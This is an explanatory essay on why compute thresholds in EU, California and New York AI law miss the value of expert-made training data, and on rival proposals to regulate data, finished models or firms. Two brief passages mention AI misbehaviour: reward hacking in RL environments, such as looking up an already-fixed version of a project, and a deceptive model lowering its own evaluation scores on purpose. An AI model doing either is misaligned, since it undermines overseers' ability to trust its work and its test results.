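# Human-generated training data and the limits of compute-based AI governance

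## How human-made data enters training, and what compute thresholds regulate

Under compute-based AI governance, lawmakers decide which AI models to oversee based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications of numbers with fractional parts). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law sets requirements for a model or its developer. The European Union, California and New York have written such thresholds into law, and the United States had a federal one from October 2023 until January 2025.

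Compute thresholds are based on the observation that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) connect compute to risk in three steps. More compute goes with fewer errors in a model's predictions, fewer errors go with more capability, and more capability goes with more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still defend it as a first filter because a developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training begins.

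Besides buying compute, developers pay programmers, doctors, bankers and lawyers to write out how they do their work, judge models' answers, and build simulated workplaces in which models practise. A FLOP count captures little of this labour. How much it captures depends on where the work enters training and which operations the law requires developers to count.

### From web text to simulated workplaces

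A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model text cut into word fragments called tokens, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely next time. The text can run to trillions of tokens, and almost none of its authors wrote it with a model in mind. A typical example is a forum thread in which one person asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error and another explains. A pre-trained model learns a lot about spreadsheets from such text, but it doesn't reliably help people with them. It may follow a question with another question, because that may well be the most likely continuation on the internet.

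Post-training supplies the habit and much of the skill. It consists of the later stages of training, which use demonstrations, ratings and graded practice that people produce on purpose. In an invented example, a bank analyst is asked to value a bottling company that generated €10 million of free cash flow last year, assuming 5% growth for five years, 2% growth after that, and a discount rate of 9%. A demonstration is the analyst's whole worked answer, including the spreadsheet with its formulas, the five yearly cash flows (worth about €45 million today), the value of everything after year five (about €121 million), and a note that almost three-quarters of the €166 million total depends on the long-run assumptions. The developer trains the model to imitate this answer token by token, a step called supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same prediction procedure as pre-training to different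 text.

People can often recognise a good answer faster than they can write one, so developers also collect ratings. A rater might see two answers to the bottling question, one that gives only the total and another that adds the warning about the long-run assumptions, and mark the second as better. Each rating is only a click and perhaps a sentence of explanation. The developer uses many such choices to train a separate program, a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, then adjusts the main model so that its answers score well with the reward model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

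Since OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, developers have put more and more compute into another kind of post-training, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns through practice. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI labs and start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, describe the procedure. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, a grader scores its attempt, and training reinforces the strategies that scored well. The simulated setting is called an RL environment. One of their examples is a clone of Excel in which the model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. Another is a clone of the Bloomberg terminal, a data service for financial professionals, with tasks such as finding five-year growth rates for a list of companies.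 A single environment like these can contain hundreds of tasks.

A fuller simulated office might put several clones side by side, say an inbox, a chat program and a shared folder, and set tasks that run across them. The model has to find the bottling company's cash flow in an email, notice that a later chat message corrects it, update the valuation and send it to the right person. A program can check the recipient and the final figure. It cannot easily check whether the covering note is any good, and for that the grader is often another model working from a rubric, a list of criteria written by an expert. A rubric for the valuation might read as follows:

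- 3 points for discounting the long-run value over five years and not six
- 2 points for saying how much of the total depends on that value
- 1 point for keeping the growth rate in its own cell, so that a colleague can change it
- minus 3 points for any cash flow that the source documents do not support

The expert writes this list once, and it then scores every attempt the model makes at the task.

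Much of the labour goes into calibrating the difficulty of tasks. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the scores provide no signal for training. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Models can also score well without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. In a coding task, a model may look up a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Builders go through many rounds of checking before a grader is reliable.

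Developers also reuse data across training stages, taking successful attempts from RL environments and using them as demonstrations. An attempt that a person has verified is called a gold trajectory. One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to use the environments this way because imitation is much easier than running reinforcement learning at large scale.

### Where the data comes from

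The forum thread above is public web text, which developers collect with automated crawlers. The valuation, the rating, the rubric and the simulated office would all be commissioned data, which people produce to a developer's order, either in-house or through a data vendor. A data vendor recruits people to produce training data and sells the result to AI developers. Licensed data is existing material, such as news archives or company records, that a developer pays to use. User data comes from people working with a product, and includes their conversations and the suggestions they accept or reject. AI-made data, also called synthetic data, is generated by a model, and training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. According to Mondaq, the EU's template for public summaries of training data has separate entries for licensed, web-scraped, user and AI-made data.

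Proprietary data cuts across this list. It means commissioned, licensed or internal data that is not available to the public.

These labels describe origin, and a single training example can have more than one origin. Suppose an expert spends a day writing a task and its rubric, and the model then makes 128 attempts at the task. The attempts are AI-made, but they would be close to useless without the expert's rubric to separate the good ones from the bad. There is no agreed way to count such attempts when measuring how much human data went into a model.

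### Counting the operations

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from what happens to each token. Predicting it takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations (the forward pass). Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which makes 4 more (the backward pass). The formula suits dense models, those that use all their parameters on every token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) work through a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

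6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at peak speed. At that rate, the Commission's example would take about 400 chips running for a week, and the EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000. Real training runs use only part of a chip's peak speed. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. The Commission accepts any method whose result the developer believes to be accurate within 30%.

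The formula counts tokens without regard to their quality. If the developer of the 3.8-billion-parameter model added a billion tokens of expert demonstrations (about 750 million words, far more than one profession could write quickly), this would add about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.03% of the total. A billion tokens of forum chatter would add the same amount. Training in RL environments uses more operations because the model has to generate every attempt before learning from it, but the count still depends on the number and length of the attempts, and a careful rubric takes as much compute as a sloppy one of the same length.

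### What the EU threshold covers

Under Article 51 of the AI Act (European Commission text of July 2026), a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk, which roughly means a risk specific to the most advanced models that could do significant harm across the EU. Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated 2026), but the threshold did not change.

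A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. *Article 55* then requires it to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The developer may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones despite its training compute, but it bears the burden of proof. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

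The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model generating language, images or video is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, chiefly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content.

Recital 111, in the European Commission's text, counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward the 10^25 threshold, and the guidelines widen this to all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Under that rule, a model's attempts in RL environments should also count, though the guidelines' annex on compute does not list them. Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, the training of reward models, and the training of a parent model used in distillation.

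Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples, does not make them public, and trains on the best 10 should count the compute used to generate all 100. Text written by people adds no generation compute to the count. If experts write ten worked answers, the developer counts only the training on those ten, at 6 operations per parameter per token. If a model the same size as the one being trained generates a hundred answers and the developer keeps ten, generation adds about 2 operations per parameter per token for all hundred, and the total FLOP count is more than four times as high.

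Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should count only pre-training compute, because the known statistical laws relate performance to pre-training compute and developers fine-tune so often that constant re-measurement would be a burden. They also point out that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. That last argument is much weaker now that labs use so much compute for reinforcement learning. Even in 2024, it was hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

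Under a separate rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A bank that fine-tuned a model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP on its own records would take on these duties only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

### California, New York and the revoked federal order

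California's threshold is ten times the EU's. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimates, renting the chips for a run at California's threshold would cost about $70 million, compared with $7 million at the EU's.

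SB 53's heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which the legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes as those with annual revenue over $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, summarises these risks with examples such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An analysis for the California Legislature also lists transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and whistleblower protections. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and crossing the 10^26-operation threshold does not by itself require a developer to withhold a model.

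The legislators seem to have doubted that the threshold would be adequate for long. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), ETO AGORA's copy of the bill, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation.

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The first version covered developers of models above 10^26 operations, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The amendments narrowed the group of covered developers, reduced the penalties and aligned key definitions with those in California's law, which also uses 10^26. Developers of frontier models will have to file disclosures, publish risk management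 documents and report safety incidents. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers, in which large developers again have the most significant obligations. The Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), a difference from California that may matter later.

Both states took their threshold from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order did not specify which stages of training counted toward the threshold. According to *The role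 of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, "training compute" has commonly meant only the final pre-training run. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, and no federal compute threshold has replaced it.

### Where lawmakers already took data into account

Neither the EU nor the Biden administration relied on a single number. Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk when its compute is below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria the Commission must consider, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the quality or size of the data set, the number of parameters, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users.

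On paper, EU law can already reach a modest model with exceptional data, but this is difficult to apply in practice. Annex XIII has no test for data quality. Its only yardstick for the data set is the number of tokens, which measures size and is already one of the two inputs to the FLOP formula. The Commission would also have to notice the model, because the duty to notify starts from the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, and a developer below that line has no reason to come forward. The Commission can ask for the technical documentation of any general-purpose model, which includes information on training data, but someone would first have to suspect that the model warranted a request.

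For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins, Executive Order 14110 lowered the reporting threshold from the general 10^26 operations to 10^23. Even a small language model can exceed that lower threshold; one in the Commission's guidelines, with about 1.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, used 1.6 × 10^23 operations. The drafters evidently lowered the threshold for this data because they thought a small model could be dangerous if it had learned certain things. But they considered only the data's subject matter. A model trained on expert-written laboratory protocols in plain English would still have been subject to the general threshold, since protocols are not sequences. Article 51 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 each set one threshold for all kinds of training data. The EU Act mentions biological sequences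 only in Annex XIII, as an example of a model's inputs and outputs.

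## Three views on what regulators should track

The EU's extra criteria and the revoked US threshold for biological data were exceptions in rules that otherwise sort models by training compute. Lawmakers could still choose another basis. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, counts three US states with frontier AI statutes and notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal law. It also says that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases on criteria it has not specified. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of existing frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that they agree on much of the method, such as assessing risks and publishing safety plans, but disagree on what to govern.

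One group of writers would keep compute as the trigger for regulation. A second would have governments oversee human-made data too, and a third would have them look at finished models or the companies that build them.

### Keep compute as the trigger

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, laid out why a government would start with compute. Heim and Koessler applied that case to thresholds later the same year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in a publication on AI policy, defended thresholds that autumn, a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of California's present law. Their combined argument runs roughly as follows:

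1. Regulators have to catch some dangers before anyone uses a model, so the trigger must work during development.
2. New dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute.
3. Governments can find, withhold and count compute more easily than any other input.
4. A threshold only selects models for closer examination, so it can be crude.
5. No other measure does this sorting as well.

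Regulators could instead wait and police how people use models. Sastry and colleagues doubt that this would catch the worst cases, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. Anyone who downloads or steals the parameters can run copies that no regulator will find. Brief use can also do disproportionate harm, since one session might yield the design of a new pathogen, which can then be shared like any other file. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that training compute leaves out a lot that happens after training. Developers attach search tools, chain models together and accept book-length inputs, all of which add little or nothing to training FLOP. Somebody could give a model sensitive biological data in a prompt without changing its FLOP count. Heim and Koessler mostly concede this. They want most AI rules,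 such as those on hiring discrimination, copyright and liability for damage, to ignore compute, and they would keep thresholds for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

The case for tracking compute depends mostly on the link between compute and ability. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, and argue that developers kept paying for more because the models kept improving. Transformer adds that frontier language models arrive in waves of similar compute and similar ability. A regulator can therefore set a threshold just above the current wave, test any model that crosses it, and raise the threshold if the tests find nothing alarming.

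In one of Hooker's counterexamples, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms the older Falcon model with 180 billion. But training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives an estimate of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which implies about 15 trillion tokens. If the 8-billion version was trained on as many, it used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. It would then have had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. This gap is less dramatic, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to rank models by FLOP. Transformer argues that thresholds are for spotting where a dangerous ability first appears. The article does not address what to do once smaller models catch up.

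Reasoning models such as o1 are a harder problem because so much of their improvement came after pre-training. Caputo (2025) sees increasing evidence that the trend toward ever larger pre-training runs is ending, which has serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue. Heim and Koessler had expected post-training to keep improving models, but not enough for a small one to skip several generations. Transformer suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for answering queries, or adding a clause for models about as capable as those above the compute threshold. It calls the last idea "a bit of a fudge". The clause would also be expensive to apply, because someone would first have to test models below the threshold, and the threshold was meant to avoid those tests.

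The practical advantages of compute are easier to establish, at least for chips. Sastry and colleagues name four. Large clusters are detectable: 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, in buildings that show up on satellite images. They are excludable, meaning that the owner can keep others from using them, if need be by pulling the plug, and a chip that is busy with one job can't do another. A published dataset has neither feature, since anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. And the supply is concentrated. When the paper came out, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. The paper grades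 the other ingredients of AI, and the trained model itself, on the same four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These grades are the researchers' own judgements, and the grades for compute mostly describe hardware. A compute threshold applies to a training run, which is harder to observe. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre doesn't reveal what anyone is training inside it, and that no full standard yet existed for measuring a model's training compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some recommended methods would let developers leave out large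 parts of their work, for instance by counting only end-to-end training runs or ignoring discarded branches. Hooker asks how to count the compute for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each input, or for several separately trained models whose parameters the developer then averages.

Heim and Koessler reply that compute for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, so the exact method hardly matters. That is reasonable for a model far from the threshold, but not for one just under it whose developer can choose between methods. The European Commission's guidelines have since settled several of these questions, though they allow a 30% tolerance. Outright concealment seems less likely because, as Transformer points out, a company would have to spend hundreds of millions on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught.

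Because compute is such a rough guide, Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only to identify models for regulators to examine. Evaluations of a model's capabilities would then determine which safeguards it needs, and a developer whose model turns out to pose little risk could drop precautions it had already taken. They compare this with US rules on contaminated sites, where a concentration above a set level leads to a full risk assessment, and with the EU's Digital Services Act, which singles out platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. They argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome duties.

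This handles harmless models above the threshold. But a dangerous model below it never reaches the evaluation stage, and Hooker expects more such misses as small models improve. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten to allow for better post-training methods, and would bring in other measures if the link between compute and risk weakens. The margin needed depends on how much ability a developer can add with little compute, such as by buying expert data.

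Any rival measure would have to work as early and as cheaply as compute. Transformer argues that the number of users, a model's demonstrated impact and the money spent on it all correlate less with performance than compute does, and that regulators can measure many such things only after release. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would catch more, but it would require thousands of evaluations of models that can be expected to pose no risk, and many start-ups couldn't afford them. The article gives no figures for the correlations. Its claim about money is also odd, because elsewhere it praises compute thresholds for tracking cost closely.

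In a preliminary ranking of eleven measures, Heim and Koessler rate compute's correlation with risk as only "medium". Training data gets the same rating, and capability evaluations get a higher one. Compute still ranks higher overall because regulators can measure it easily, developers can't easily evade it, and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. A compute figure doesn't indicate the quality of a model's training data, but they add that it does roughly indicate the quantity if the developer plans sensibly.

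### Oversee human-made data as a separate input

That gap is where the case for following data begins. Its supporters want rather different things. Gupta and colleagues, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, are concerned with what datasets contain. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, a law and philosophy student writing for the site Lawfare, wants to stop American vendors from selling to Chinese developers. Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data* (2026), an essay named after OpenAI's giant data-centre project, wants a collection effort to match the spending on compute, and proposes no oversight at all. Still, their arguments fit together:

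1. What a model can do depends on its data as well as on its size and compute.
2. The data developers now lack is private or unrecorded, and obtaining it takes people and money.
3. Developers therefore train on different data, and equal compute no longer means equal ability.
4. A few vendors and a few buyers handle much of this data, so a government could oversee the trade.
5. Current law hardly touches it.

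To illustrate how much a model's abilities depend on its data, Gupta and colleagues give the extreme case of a model with trillions of parameters that, if trained only on Shakespeare, might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. Their real examples are of small models that do well with the right training data. UniLSeg, which has 170 million parameters, scores 81.7 on a common test of picking out the part of a photograph that matches a description, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scores 73.4. After fine-tuning in the use of retrieved documents, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters overtook GPT-3.5, normally much the stronger of the two, at answering questions.

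They suggest that a model first needs enough parameters to become fluent, in a language or another kind of output, and that its correctness then depends mainly on data. Hooker makes the related point that removing duplicates and low-quality data saves compute. If a developer can drop half of its tokens without losing performance, the FLOP count also falls by half.

This evidence concerns the content and quality of data in general and doesn't isolate the effect of experts writing data to order. A specialised image model also differs in design from a general one, so the data doesn't account for all of its score. And lawmakers wrote compute thresholds with general-purpose models in mind, whose developers, as Heim and Koessler note, tend to scale data and compute together. But a dangerous capability can be narrow. A model that was excellent at one kind of laboratory work and mediocre at everything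 else could stay far below a general threshold.

Depue's argument about scarcity starts from an estimate that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text, around twenty times what the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on. The hard maths and coding tasks with checkable answers that were first used for reinforcement learning are also running short. Much of the remaining data is in company files and people's heads, such as tacit knowledge, undocumented procedures and cases that nobody wrote up. Depue thinks models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for those fields. The speed of automation, on this view, depends on how fast developers can collect that data. Depue suggests starting with a census of what data exists and what is missing, and persuading important companies to stop deleting their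 records.

Depue therefore projects that AI labs will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Labs already pay vendors about $7 billion a year, which Depue expects to grow more than tenfold. Depue also argues that data budgets should rise to a significant fraction of compute budgets because data is just as important. Tenfold growth would bring vendor spending to only $70 billion. Reaching $100 billion would require about fourteenfold growth, or nearly doubling every year for four years, unless the labs' in-house data collection, which the $7 billion excludes, makes up the difference. Data and compute could also be equally important and still differ enormously in price. The $100 billion is an informed guess, and Depue doesn't estimate how quickly vendors could find and manage enough experts to earn that much.

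*Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), questions whether usable data has run out. IFP also considers commissioned data a poor remedy, with small gains at high cost and on a limited scale. One reader of Depue's essay pointed out that a fruit fly avoids a smell after a single shock, so AI's need for so much data may be a flaw of present designs that researchers will fix. Another expected companies to keep their valuable records to themselves, which would make the data scarcer still, and hoped for models that learn on the job inside each customer's systems. Depue had anticipated the point about learning efficiency, arguing that even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Small gains can also justify the high cost of commissioned data, because a system that does all of a job is worth much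 more than one that does 99% of it.

If every developer could get the same data, a regulator could compare them by compute alone. Depue thinks this was roughly true when labs trained on the same internet, and that it explains why their models felt so alike. Labs now order their own data, and Depue attributes much of OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused collection of data and custom tasks in those fields. Dagher notes that an RL environment sold exclusively to one buyer costs four to five times as much as one the vendor can resell.

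Neither point is conclusive. Depue credits both the data and dedicated research teams without separating their effects, and training on custom tasks also takes compute. The price premium may only make up for lost sales, since a vendor that could have sold to five labs must charge a single lab about five times as much to earn the same revenue. Still, labs are paying the premium, and they are better placed than anyone to judge what exclusive data does for their models.

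Sastry and colleagues appear to disagree with Dagher about whether a government could oversee the trade. They rated data "low" for both detectability and concentration of supply. Dagher describes a market in which four US companies hold more than 75%, by one industry count, and sell to a handful of well-known customers. Both can be right, because the 2024 ratings covered all kinds of data, including web text, while Dagher is writing about data made to order. Dagher proposes extending a Justice Department rule on sales of personal data. The extended rule would apply to vendors, so it would miss data that developers produce in-house. Some data would still leak, as Dagher accepts, but chips are smuggled too, and export controls still raise the cost of getting them.

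The one US threshold that depended on the type of data was easy to avoid. It applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so, as Hooker points out, a developer could stay exempt by keeping such sequences just under half of the training data. Two existing models that could already work with biological sequences would probably not have been covered.

Dagher writes that policymakers "completely ignore data providers". This is fair to say of vendors, because the compute laws put their duties on developers, but it overstates the neglect of data itself, which the EU addresses through its criteria and its public summaries of training content. Gupta and colleagues think existing law already covers much of what matters, since there are rules on personal information, classified material and images of child abuse, and a model that never sees such material is very unlikely to reproduce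 it. Gupta and colleagues would apply those rules to training sets, improve automatic filters and standardise the documentation of datasets. But rules against forbidden content don't cover data whose only effect is to make a model better at its work, such as a banker's rubric for valuing a bottling company, which contains nothing private or illegal.

### Judge models or companies

Hooker would compare finished models with one another, using compute as one measure among several. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, would regulate the large developers as firms. They agree that a fixed compute line won't last, and go in different directions from there:

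1. The relation between any one technical input and risk changes too fast for a fixed number in law.
2. Regulators can do better by ranking models on several measures at once.
3. Many serious risks come from how a company operates and don't belong to any single model.
4. The companies at the frontier are few, and their spending identifies them.

Hooker contrasts compute with birth weight, where fixed cut-offs for extra care have lasted because the distribution of birth weights hardly changes from year to year. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of how AI does change. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a far smaller version, o1-mini. Although o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Soon afterwards, o3-mini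 matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

They also list questions that anyone writing a legal definition of training compute would have to answer. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, do the lost operations count? If a model keeps learning after release, is every use of it also training? And if a covered model produces a more efficient design, does the law cover a small model built on that design?

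Regulators can update a compute threshold, which is the usual defence of using one, but Heim and Koessler show why this is difficult. As training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But lowering it brings in start-ups and academics who can't easily afford to comply, so there is also a reason to raise it. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

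Hooker's alternative is a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would score models on a risk index that combines compute with tests for specific dangers and perhaps a measure of general performance, then examine the top 5 to 10%. The EU sets its poverty line similarly, at 60% of median income. If developers released 200 models in a year, 10 to 20 would get extra scrutiny. This workload would be predictable, and new government safety institutes could learn from it.

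A fixed quota would have regulators examine 10 to 20 models whether none or 50 were dangerous. Developers could shift the cut-off by releasing many minor variants, and couldn't be sure before training whether a model would qualify. The tests are also unreliable. Heim and Koessler note that results change with small differences in wording, that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, and that a company or a deceptive model might lower the scores on purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous abilities triggered legal duties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Combining several measures, as Hooker proposes, makes the index harder to manipulate, but a developer who knows the formula can still aim just below the cut-off, at the 89th percentile.

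Some of the failures that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan involve no particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Other failures arise from combinations of models. In one of their examples, a developer has a powerful agent that lacks secret, dangerous information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has learned some from non-public data. The two together could be far more dangerous than either alone, and regulators couldn't detect this from each model's FLOP count. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where an internal failure can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug doesn't normally change after it leaves the factory. American regulators therefore supervise many financial companies as firms but approve drugs one at a time.

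One could accept all this and still use compute to choose which firms to regulate. California's SB 53 does something similar by pairing its compute threshold with a revenue test for the heaviest duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such combinations could be a sensible intermediate step, but object that they keep some of the compute threshold's weaknesses.

Their own sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The sample text counts any activity "intended to develop or train" an advanced model. Paying experts to write rubrics seems to qualify, so spending on data would count the same as spending on chips. A developer that spent $600 million on compute and $500 million on commissioned data would cross the line, but it would not cross a $1 billion line for compute spending alone, a variant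 the paper also allows. Read literally, the text might even cover a data vendor with a large enough payroll. The trigger alone wouldn't show a regulator which data a company had bought or what its models had learned from it, so whether the regulator found out would depend on the duties attached to the trigger.

A company might try to avoid Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. They answer that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer for what should happen if dangerous abilities spread to smaller developers. A small company with modest compute and exceptional data would escape both their trigger and a compute threshold.

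Some form of firm-based oversight may be coming. According to a 2026 article in Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body under government supervision whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Critics expect that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle development. Someone would also still have to decide whether to define a frontier developer by compute, spending or capability.

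### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about values. People who most fear missing a dangerous model will put up with more false alarms than people who most fear burdening start-ups, and no measurement can settle that. The positions also overlap, since Heim and Koessler would add other measures as compute becomes less informative and Hooker keeps compute in the index. The rest turns largely on questions of fact:

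- How closely does training compute still match capability among the strongest models, and how often do models below the legal thresholds reach the frontier?
- How much of recent progress depends on data that people make, and how far can AI-made data replace it?
- How much do developers spend on commissioned data, and who produces it?
- Which archives and work records can developers license or buy, and on what terms?
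- Can an outsider detect proprietary data, count it in some agreed unit, and keep it from spreading?
- How much do the disclosure laws already in force reveal about what developers train on?

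## Whether training compute still identifies the most capable models

Checking whether compute still tracks capability requires knowing how much compute the strongest models used, which their developers seldom publish. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. "In many cases they used considerably less," Kaplan added. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

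Outside estimates had been far off. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November the former White House adviser objected that the proposed federal threshold was about a hundred times below the leading models. Most of the year's Claude models turn out to be less than ten times above it. Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed compute estimates on LessWrong, had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOPs for Anthropic's Opus 4 series. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov worked through the implications of a figure four times lower, about 7.5 × 10^25.

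Part of Nesov's revision concerns the number format the chips use. A chip usually performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. An outsider who knows how many chips a developer ran and for how long, but not which format they used, can therefore misestimate training compute by a factor of two or more. This weakens the claim that inspectors can measure compute by counting hardware, at least for models near a threshold.

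### Which models the legal thresholds still cover

The EU's 10^25 threshold probably still covers nearly all of these models, but California's 10^26 threshold does not cover most of them. A Claude model below California's threshold isn't a "frontier model" under SB 53, however capable it is, so the law's duties for individual frontier models don't apply to it. New York's amended Act uses California's definitions and will probably leave the same gap.

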